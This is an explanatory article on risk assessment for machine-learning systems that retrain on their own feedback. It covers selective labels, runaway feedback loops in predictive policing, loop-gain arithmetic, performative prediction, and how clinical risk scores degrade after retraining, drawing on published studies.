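# Risk assessment for AI systems that retrain on their own feedback

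## What is a system that retrains on its own feedback?

Some AI systems learn from the results of their own work. A bank's credit-scoring system approves loans, and once the bank sees who repaid, the bank trains a new version on the repayment records. A video site recommends clips, records what people watch, and trains on those records. This process is called retraining, and it can run with little or no human action. The system helps produce the records it learns from, which makes its risks harder to judge. The bank never finds out how refused applicants would have repaid, and the video site knows little about clips it did not show. Even a careful test of today's version therefore leaves much unknown about next month's version.

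### Models, labels and versions

The FDA, the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices, defines a machine learning model in its glossary of AI terms as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction for input data. In the lending case, the input is what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and credit score, which practitioners call features. The output is an estimated probability of repayment.

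An algorithm derives the rule that connects the two from training data, so nobody writes it by hand. Here the training data consists of thousands of past loans, each with its features and a label. The label is the recorded answer that the model should have given, either repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. The developers keep other examples out of training and use them as test data to estimate how well the model will do on new applicants.

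A version is the model with one particular setting of those parameters. Retraining on newer loans produces a new version even if the program code hasn't changed, and the new version can differ from the old in ways nobody intended. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) points out that changing only the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model, and that adding data sometimes lowers accuracy.

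### One retraining cycle

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the path from person to decision as a chain of functions. In lending, for example, an applicant has some real capacity to repay, θ, which nobody can observe directly. The bank sees only the applicant's features, x, which the model f turns into a prediction, ŷ = f(x). The bank then applies a decision rule, usually a threshold, and lends (d = 1) if ŷ reaches the cut-off or refuses (d = 0) if it does not. The borrower later repays or defaults, and this outcome, y, becomes the label. The bank adds the pair (x, y) to its past cases and trains the next f on the enlarged set.

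Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, describes a typical order for the checks before and after training. The pipeline first confirms that the incoming data have the expected form, and stops if they do not. It then trains the new model, measures it on test data, and compares it with the current one, both overall and on segments such as customer regions. The new model then goes through a trial on live traffic before it replaces the current one. A retraining cycle is one round of this process, from collecting data to putting a new version into use.

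A system has a feedback loop when its outputs affect the data that later train it. Retraining alone does not create one. A weather model can retrain every night on fresh measurements without a feedback loop, because its forecasts do not affect the weather. The bank has one because version 1's refusals determine which repayment records version 2 can learn from. Outcomes recorded only for cases the system chose are usually called selective labels. If the bank could learn the outcome for every applicant, including those it refused, this particular loop would disappear even if the bank kept retraining.

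### What "autonomously" means

"Autonomous" can describe how a system makes decisions or how it retrains. The FDA's glossary uses the first sense, defining an autonomous AI product as one that makes decisions and performs tasks without human intervention. Such a product may decide thousands of cases a day and never change, while a system that only advises a doctor, who has the final say on every patient, may retrain itself every night. Autonomy in retraining comes in degrees.

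A fixed model has no feedback loop. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same output and use does not change the model. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, noted that the AI medical software the agency had cleared by then was typically locked. Fixed models become outdated as the world changes, but many firms keep them anyway. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a reasonable fear that automatic retraining can make a model worse at something important while its average accuracy rises, and that nobody will notice until a critical document goes astray.

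When staff retrain a model on a schedule, they extract the data, train and evaluate the model, and hand it to the engineers who run it. Google Cloud describes this as common in businesses that are new to machine learning, with a new version perhaps a couple of times a year. None of this retraining is autonomous, but the feedback loop can still run because retraining by hand does not remove the old version's influence from the data.

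The next step up is automatic retraining behind a release gate, the set of tests and approvals that a new version must pass before it replaces the current one. Retraining starts on a set date, or when enough new data arrives, measured performance falls or the inputs shift. The pipeline then trains a new version, tests it and releases it if it passes. At this step, "autonomously" means that nobody has to look at a version unless the gate stops it. People use their judgement earlier, when they choose the tests and the pass marks.

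Răduță and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind for sorting business documents. A small model labels most pages. Pages it labels with low confidence go to a large language model, whose more confident labels are then used for training. Each retrained candidate must pass two checks. Its F1 score must not fall on any category that the firm has marked as critical. This score combines the share of pages assigned to a category that belong there with the share of that category's pages that the model finds. The candidate's results also must not fall on a frozen reference set, a test set that is fixed at launch and never used for training.

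The team tried a simplified version on news articles. The small model started at a deliberately weak 66.1% accuracy. One retrain on the language model's labels raised this to 71.8%, and the gate accepted the new model. The team then gave wrong labels to 60% of the business articles. The resulting candidate had an F1 score of 0.345 on business news, compared with 0.609 for the model in use, and the gate blocked it. This is a useful check that the mechanism works, but the planted error was so large that most tests would have caught it, and the team did not try data that shift over time. The first check also protects only categories that someone has declared critical, so every candidate passes it if none are declared.

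In continuous learning, the parameters change with each new case or small batch, without pauses between rounds of retraining. People set the learning rule and its limits beforehand, then monitor the system. The FDA's discussion paper divides adaptation into "learning", in which the algorithm works out a change from new cases, and "updating", in which the changed version goes into use. A release gate sits between the two stages. In a fully continuous system, the time between them shrinks towards zero, and there may be no point at which a new version is finished but not yet in use.

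The boundary between these arrangements is not sharp. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, place retraining on a range from periodic training on the full collection, through training on a recent window, to online and continual learning. A gated pipeline can also update very quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' reactions into a new, tested version as often as every five hours. According to *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026), production recommender systems may change so often that sampling from them again later may no longer give valid results. The terms overlap too. Hatherley's "continuous updating" means that monitoring, data collection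 and updates all run on an ongoing basis, which could also be true of a gated pipeline.

### Where the output comes back in

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned about these loops in 2015 in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might pick the products on a shopping page and another the reviews. Improving the first changes how people click on the reviews, which then changes how the second system behaves, although neither team has touched the other's code. Hidden loops can also link systems at different companies, as when a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model alters how another firm's model buys and bids. The paper also noted that loops are harder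 to spot when they work gradually, as they may when a firm rarely updates its model, so a slow schedule run by staff is not obviously safer.

Pagan and colleagues later reviewed 24 papers on such loops and produced a more detailed classification for a single system. They identify five parts of the chain that a decision can change.

- Which cases arrive (the sampling loop). A voice assistant understands native speakers better than others. Non-native speakers give up on it, the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next version may serve the people who left even worse.
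- The individuals themselves (the individual loop). A news app keeps showing someone articles on one side of a political question, and that person's opinion moves. The records are accurate; the reader has changed.
- Their recorded features (the feature loop). A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises, so the next application looks stronger, whether or not the borrower's real capacity to repay has changed.
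- The model's later training data (the "ML model" loop). An employer's hiring system learns how well people do the job only from those it hired.
- The outcomes (the outcome loop). A bank judges a customer risky and charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, and the default then enters the records as a label.

Pagan and colleagues use "feedback loop" a little more broadly than the definition above. Their term also covers cases where the model stays fixed, as when a changed credit score alters the bank's next decision. Retraining carries the effect into the next version of the model.

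The point where feedback enters the system determines what kind of repair could work. Better measurement can help where decisions distort the recorded features, but it does not help with the news reader, because the app already measured the clicks correctly. If feedback changes who arrives or whose outcomes the system records, more data on the people who remain will not make up for those who are missing. Lending can have all five loops at once. Some loops also have a strategic form, as when applicants open several credit lines to look more creditworthy than they are.

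A loop can be harmful or helpful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested than the other in a particular item. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and new users tended to resemble those already there. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 people to 89. In another run, both groups were equally interested, but the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop brought in new, accurate click data, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. These are toy models in which the designers chose how people respond, but they show that the presence of a loop does not determine the direction or size of its effect.

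### Drift, degradation and contamination

Drift is change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the outcome it predicts. Afdideh and colleagues use the usual terms, calling a change in the data covariate shift and a change in the relation concept drift. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, also distinguish drift that the model causes from drift that happens regardless of the model. A hospital's patients change as the population ages, whatever software the hospital runs. But a model that flags patients likely to be readmitted prompts follow-up care that prevents some readmissions, which changes the relation the model learned.

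Degradation is a decline in how well the system does its task, whatever the cause. Drift often causes it, but a bad retrain on stable data can too.

Data contamination occurs when material that does not represent what the model should learn enters its training data, including the model's own outputs and examples that someone planted deliberately. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes two ways this can happen unnoticed. Model-written text ends up in public collections that later models train on, and people hired to label data hand the work to another AI model. Repeated training on generated data can make a generative model's output less varied and less accurate, which is called model collapse.

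### Why an impact assessment lapses

An impact assessment documents whom a system may harm, how, and what its operator will do about it. The bank's assessment might cover error rates for different groups of applicants, what a wrongly refused applicant stands to lose, how to appeal, and who is responsible for the result. Some of this information is about the bank itself, but the error rates apply to only one version of the model.

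A little notation shows what happens to them. Write D(f) for the data that arise once model f is in use, and ℓ(z; f) for the size of f's error on a case z. Ordinary testing averages the error over a fixed data set. The people affected experience the average over D(f), which Fybish and Susnjak, following earlier work, call the performative risk:

PR(f) = E[ℓ(z; f)], with z drawn from D(f).

The model appears twice in that expression. Replacing version 1 with version 2 changes the errors and may also change the population on which the model makes them. Testing version 2 on data collected under version 1 accounts for the change in errors but not for any change in population.

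Updates can also invalidate other findings in the assessment. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) warns that updating a model can change the property an auditor examined, and that the owner may even replace a simple, readable model with a neural network. In Hatherley's medical example, a doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis, but after an update, a second patient with the same details gets a different one. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily the right one. Users also learn when to trust a system, and an update can make what they learned unreliable, so a doctor and the system together may perform worse for a while even if the model has improved. If two hospitals each retrain their own copy on local patients, an assessment of one copy does not describe the other.

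*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when a model changes materially, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) takes a similar view of language models that a firm rents from a provider. It argues that certifying the system once is not enough, and that any sign of a changed model should trigger a new audit. A system that retrains itself is designed to change its model every cycle, so by this standard every cycle triggers a new audit.

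Documentation practices and regulation both developed around models that don't change after release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, criticizes existing forms of documentation for not examining feedback and performance after launch, and proposes Reward Reports, which are meant to be updated over time. The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that the traditional approach to regulating medical devices "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". When a system retrains every month or every five hours, the measurements in an assessment need repeating with each version, but its description of the process holds until somebody changes the process. That description covers which data the system collects, which loops connect the data to the system's own outputs, what the release gate tests, and who can stop a release.

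## When does such a system amplify its own errors?

An error in one version of a retraining system can fade, persist or grow in later versions. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the system's decisions affect its next training data.

### Selective labels

With selective labels, such as a bank's repayment records, whether an error persists can depend on its direction. Suppose the bank's first model gives applicants with short credit histories a 70% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 90%. The bank lends only above 80%, so it refuses them all. The training sets for versions 2 and 3 then contain no repayment records for this group, and so no evidence against the estimate.

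If the model instead estimates a 90% chance of repayment when the true figure is 70%, the bank lends, three in ten borrowers default, and the next version corrects the estimate. The bank loses money on excessive optimism only until that correction, but excessive pessimism can last as long as the cut-off does. The bank can't detect this pessimism from its accuracy figures either, because the test data come from the same approved loans.

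*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, deals with a harder version, in which people made past decisions using information that nobody recorded. Suppose loan officers approved applicants with short histories only after a reassuring interview. The records would show this group repaying well, and a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of lending to applicants who would have failed the interview. Selective labels can therefore bias a model in either direction. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives bail as an example, because when a judge refuses it, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

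Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction for evaluating models on such data. It relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. For example, a bank knows how loans turned out for the 90% of applicants whom a lenient loan officer approved. The model rejects those it rates riskiest until 80% of the original applicants remain. The bank then compares their default rate with the rate among applicants approved by a stricter officer, who accepted 80%. The comparison is fair only if both officers received similar applicants, and it cannot cover people whom the lenient officer refused.

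D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating a new system with data from the decision process it is supposed to improve. These methods help people judge a model, but they do not add the refused applicants' outcomes to the next training set.

### Two districts and one police officer

In the lending example, the error stays the same size. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how an error can grow. Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The paper's simplest model has two districts and one officer.

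Each day the officer visits one of the two districts, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of all recorded incidents. If the officer finds an incident, the police add it to that district's records. Nobody records anything in the other district. The officer is unbiased, in that the chance of finding an incident on a visit equals the district's true crime rate.

Suppose the true rates are 10% in district A and 11% in district B, each district starts with 100 recorded incidents, and the police make 1,000 patrols per round. We follow the average outcome.

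| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | New incidents in A | New incidents in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 492 | 508 | 49.2 | 55.9 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 486 | 514 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 481 | 519 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 477 | 523 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 52.7% |

District B has 52.4% of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues take that as its proper share of patrols. The system reaches this share between rounds 4 and 5 and then exceeds it, because more patrols in B produce more records there, which bring more patrols. They prove that B's share tends to 100%, however small the difference in true rates.

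If the districts have exactly equal crime rates, patrols settle at a random split whose distribution depends on the starting records. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely. If each starts with 100, B's share usually ends up between 43% and 57%. Ensign and colleagues took counts of 609 and 379 records from two areas of Oakland, California. With those starting counts, the first area would end up with about 62% of patrols on average even if both had the same amount of crime. An officer who instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day would soon discover that the rates were equal.

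A long-run limit doesn't show how quickly a system approaches it, which matters when assessing a real system. In the example with 10% and 11%, B's share takes about 170 rounds to reach 60% and tens of billions of rounds to reach 90%, since each round adds a smaller fraction to the accumulated records. But if the system trains only on the latest round, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, and B's share passes 90% after 24 rounds. Training on recent data is a common defense against drift, but here it makes the loop much faster. Ensign and colleagues included some forgetting in their simulation by giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols ended up in the busier of the two Oakland areas, whose proper share was 56.7%.

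One correction is to discount incidents found where patrols were more likely. With two areas, A and B, the system keeps each incident that an officer finds in one area with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. They find 99 incidents, and the system keeps a tenth of them, or 9.9 on average. The 100 patrols in A find 10 incidents, and the system keeps nine tenths, or 9 on average. The ratio of kept records is then 11 to 10, which matches the true ratio of B's incident rate to A's.

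In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the right shares in the two-district model and with the algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. But it keeps only about 19 of the 109 incidents in the example. It also works only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. If a police force only ever visits the top-ranked places, reweighting cannot recover what happened elsewhere.

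Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and officers' own discoveries count equally, and both match the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, compared with 100% from discoveries alone. They stress that some error always remains, but it's small in this case. The result depends heavily on the assumption that reports match true crime.

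### Oakland, and the replies

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) had already simulated such a loop with real police records. It used PredPol's published algorithm, which borrows from earthquake modeling. The algorithm gives each grid square of the city a baseline crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

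Lum and Isaac first compared Oakland's drug arrests in 2010 with an estimate of where drug users lived, built from a synthetic population and a national health survey. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

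No feedback had entered the simulation yet, so the doubled rate came entirely from the starting records. A second run added feedback by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra records in later predictions. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares grew wider than in the run without extra records. The 20% increase was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols uncover more crime, but not how much more they actually uncover.

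Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, objected that deployed systems mostly use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft, not arrests. They also used data from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where officers received a patrol map made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests in the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

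The trial is better evidence about arrests than any simulation, but it is weaker evidence about the feedback loop because it compared the algorithm with analysts and so could not detect a bias that both shared. Randomizing by day also does not isolate effects that build up over years of retraining.

Lum had answered the point about data in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland records included incidents that led to no arrest, and any record is biased if a larger share of crime is documented in some neighborhoods than in others, whether by the police or by residents. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with a simulation based on surveys in Bogotá, where between 13% and 33% of victims reported the crime, depending on the district. They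 trained a similar algorithm only on victims' reports. It predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in the district with the lowest reporting rate, and 126.1% in one district with a high rate. Patrols did not affect the data in this simulation, so the error did not grow, but nothing in the data would have corrected it either.

The size and direction of the effect seem to depend on the type of crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol and had changed the list of crimes behind its predictions. The change made it possible to compare places that patrols were told to visit with similar places that the old list would have flagged. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 flagged boxes, and weaker evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents went up. The places where a system sends patrols may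 therefore produce fewer records if it is trained on burglaries and more if it is trained on traffic offenses.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler hot-spot methods on Baltimore's crime records. The researchers ran eight scenarios of 300 days each, updating the records daily with the crimes that simulated patrols detected and, in some scenarios, with residents' reports. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight, and usually the fairest. But under PredPol, patrols became more unevenly spread between neighborhoods over time in all eight. The same happened in six scenarios with a hot-spot method that used a month of records, and in only three with one that used a long history, which fits the earlier point about memory.

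The direction of the racial bias also changed with the data. PredPol's patrols mostly shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, and toward White neighborhoods when it used data on all crimes. The simulation assumes that all crime is recorded and leaves out deterrence, so it is a poor guide to what Baltimore's police would see. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a feedback loop always produces bias in the same direction.

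### Loop gain

These disputes are largely about one quantity: how much of the next record exists because of the current prediction. Suppose a system predicts the number of incidents that the police will record in a district next month. Residents report a of them regardless of patrols, and each predicted incident brings enough patrols to add k more. If the new version simply learns the latest count, then

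next prediction = a + k × current prediction.

With a = 6 and k = 0.4, a system that starts at 20 goes to 14, then 11.6, then 10.64, and settles at 10, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. For any k between zero and one, the system settles at a/(1 − k). With the same a and k = 1.1, a system that starts at 10 goes to 17, 24.7, 33.2 and 42.5, and never stops rising.

The loop gain k is the fraction of an error in one version that the feedback loop carries into the next. If one version's prediction is too high by e, the next version's is too high by ke, and after n cycles the error is kⁿe. A one-time error therefore fades when k is below one.

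However, many errors enter more than once. A faulty sensor or a biased labeling rule may add the same error d in every cycle, on top of what remains from earlier cycles. The total is then d + kd + k²d + …, which approaches d/(1 − k) when k is between zero and one.

| Loop gain k | A one-off error of 10, ten cycles later | An error of 1 added in each of ten cycles | The same repeated error in the long run |
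|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 25.9 | 15.9 | no limit |

With a gain of 0.9, a single error fades, but an error of 1 repeated in every round of retraining builds up toward 10. The total never grows by more than 1 per round, so a release gate that compares each candidate only with the version in use could pass every candidate. This is a good reason to have a frozen reference set as well.

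The pessimistic bank has a gain of exactly one because each version repeats the whole error. The two-district model also has a gain of one when it trains only on the latest round, if we measure the imbalance as the logarithm of the ratio of B's patrols to A's. Equal crime rates leave any starting imbalance unchanged, while unequal rates add the same amount, log 1.1, every round. These additions accumulate because a gain of one does not shrink them.

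The gain k can also be negative, as it might be for burglary if patrols prevent more reports than they add. Predictions then swing above and below the resting point, and settle as long as k stays above −1. Operators of a working system cannot read k directly from the logs, because the logs do not record what would have happened under a different prediction.

### From one number to a whole model

Real models have many parameters, and their predictions change whole populations of data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends the condition to this case. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's setup, each retraining sets the model's parameters θ to the values with the lowest average error on the data that the previous version produced. The paper's theorem uses three constants.

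- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most εr apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- Joint smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the training error can change. If the parameters or a data point move by r, the slope changes by at most βr.
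- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum on how sharply the training error curves upward. A graph of the error is then a bowl with a single lowest point, and a large γ means steep sides.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two models start a distance r apart, retraining each once leaves them at most (εβ/γ)r apart. Changing the parameters by r moves the data by at most εr, which changes the slope of the error by at most εβr. If the error curves upward by at least γ everywhere, this change in slope moves its lowest point by at most εβr/γ.

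So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below one (ε < γ/β), repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, where retraining gives back the same model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example that reduces to the one-number case. Every data point has the value z = 1 + εθ, and the training error is −βzθ + (γ/2)θ². The error is lowest at θ = βz/γ, so the next θ equals β/γ + (εβ/γ) × the current θ. This has the form a + k × current, with a = β/γ and k = εβ/γ. With the ordinary squared error ½(z − θ)², β and γ are both 1, so the gain equals the sensitivity ε.

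The condition guarantees convergence, though a system that violates it may still converge. But Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each is as wrong as it could be. The outcome jumps when the prediction crosses one half, so the sensitivity of the data to the model has no finite bound.

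A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still gives essentially the same theorem and warns that there is no guarantee without all three assumptions. The training error of a neural network is generally not strongly convex, so for most large modern systems the theorem explains what makes a loop dangerous but doesn't show that any particular loop is safe.

### A stable system can still be wrong

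Retraining can converge on predictions that are still unfair. For example, two districts may have the same amount of crime, while residents report 6 incidents a month in one and 3 in the other. With a gain of 0.4, the predictions settle at 10 and 5. Both match the records, so further retraining changes nothing and a test on fresh records shows no error. But the first district still gets twice the patrols for the same amount of crime, and the loop has widened the gap from 3 reported incidents to 5 predicted ones.

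Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model produces data on which no other model has lower error. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. In one version of their biased-coin example, a group has a 70% chance of some outcome, and that chance rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and the outcome occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the actual rate to 77%.

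The optimal model is miscalibrated, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes people toward an outcome that is easier to predict. If that outcome is loan default, reducing error this way is undesirable. Neither definition depends on whether the outcomes are good for the people concerned.

When the sensitivity is small, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that their parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the error changes as a data point moves. When the feedback loop is stronger, this bound may be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the one with the highest error on its own data, and retraining reliably converges to it when the gain is between one half and one. The case is artificial, but it shows that convergence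 is not evidence that a model is good.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) describes a more realistic way for such a system to settle into a useless state. A college or employer retrains its selection model each year on a few labels from people and many from the previous version of the model. Applicants improve their applications to meet the current standard. The model labels those who pass as qualified, including some who are not, so the next training set contains more positive examples and the next model is more lenient.

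When a model that screens applicants is retrained partly on its own labels, its acceptance rate rises every round under the study's assumptions. If human labels are scarce enough, the rate approaches 100%, and the system eventually becomes stable but rejects nobody. In several data sets, this happened with 5 human labels for every 100 model labels. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, because a lenient model gives people less reason to improve.

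### Recent results on repeated retraining

Work from 2026 relaxes some of the assumptions. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) studies a cautious form of retraining that trains each version for the worst data within a set distance of the observed data. Under the paper's conditions, it converges to the neighborhood of a stable point, so some error may remain. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) adds confidence intervals for the stable point, calculated from the versions produced during retraining. A developer could use such an interval to estimate roughly where retraining is heading before it gets there, but not to judge whether that outcome is good.

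*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) may have the most practical result. It covers systems where only some of the data depend on the model. If a share α of the data is always independent of the model, the limit on the gain falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. For example, if a fifth of the training data came from a random holdout, a limit of 1.1 would fall to 0.88, and a loop that might have run away would settle.

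The same paper also covers the case where the outside world changes, so that the stable point moves from one cycle to the next. Retraining then follows the stable point more slowly when the gain is high. In the one-number case, a system with a gain of 0.4 closes 60% of the remaining distance in each cycle, compared with only 10% for a gain of 0.9.

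## How can retraining make a useful predictor worse?

A model that starts out correct can get worse with retraining because people act on its predictions. For example, hospitals use risk scores so that staff can step in before a patient deteriorates. When staff succeed, the patients' records contain warning signs followed by recovery, and a model retrained on those records learns that the signs are less dangerous than they are.

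Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and flags 200, of whom 80 would deteriorate without treatment. The model correctly predicts a 40% risk for this group. The hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and treatment halves the number who deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on the latest records.

| Version | Predicted risk for the group | Does the hospital treat them? | Patients who deteriorate | Risk shown in the new records |
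|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 80 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 40 | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 80 | 40% |

Every version matches the data it learned from, yet in every second cycle 40 patients deteriorate who would not have if they had been treated. Training on all the records so far, including those from before launch, does not solve the problem, because the average then hovers around 30% and the hospital still treats the group only about half the time.

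Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that these swings can occur without a sharp threshold. In their model, staff intervene more when the score is higher, and each version of the predictor trains only on records from the latest round. Those records pair a patient's condition before the intervention with the outcome after it. A higher prediction therefore always lowers the next one, so the loop gain is negative. The predictions settle if staff respond weakly enough, but end up alternating between two values if the response is strong.

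Retraining can also do harm when the predictions settle. Suppose the extra care lowers the group's risk by half a percentage point for every point of predicted risk. Starting from 40%, the next predictions are 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they approach 26.7%. The score now matches the records because it accounts for the care it prompts. But staff do less for these patients than they did when the score was 40%, so about 53 of the 200 deteriorate instead of 40.

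The same thing can happen to a single input. In an example from Liley and colleagues, doctors learn from a score that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so they take patients off it. If the next version of the score learns from the old prescriptions and the new outcomes, it underestimates the drug's danger.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

The damage depends on how often staff act on a warning and how often that helps. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) varied both in simulations using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two hospital systems. To simulate retraining, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the correct warnings, they changed the outcome from death to survival,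 as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model on data that included these changes.

After each retraining, the team reset the alarm threshold to keep sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model flags, at 90%. The damage therefore showed up mainly in specificity, the share of survivors whom the model leaves unflagged. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in the published study. These percentages are relative, and the 39% corresponds to this fall of 17 percentage points.

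Performance roughly stabilized after two or three rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 for a model with no effect on care, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 when 50% did. Oddly, specificity fell more between 0% and 5% than between 5% and 50%. This may be because the simulation also turned 1% of correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. These patients resemble healthy ones in the data, so the model needs a much lower threshold to catch 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect, but successful treatment alone probably does not explain the whole 39%.

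Using one model can also worsen a different model trained later. In a second simulation, a hospital first used a model to predict acute kidney injury, which often precedes death, and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths were missing from the data. The new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

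The team also simulated both models running side by side without retraining. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct warnings, the share of the mortality model's predictions that were both still valid and correct fell from 0.49 to 0.35.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Acting on a prediction can also bring about the predicted event. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment. The patient dies, and the false alarm enters the records as a correct prediction.

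The researchers used 31,269 intensive-care stays and started with a model that raised a false alarm for 20% of survivors. With each update, the false-alarm rate on untouched test data rose, even though they reset the threshold every time to bring it back to 20%. The resets failed because the records they used to set the threshold counted many earlier false alarms as deaths. The AUC stayed stable because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the false death labels raised predicted risks without changing the ranking much.

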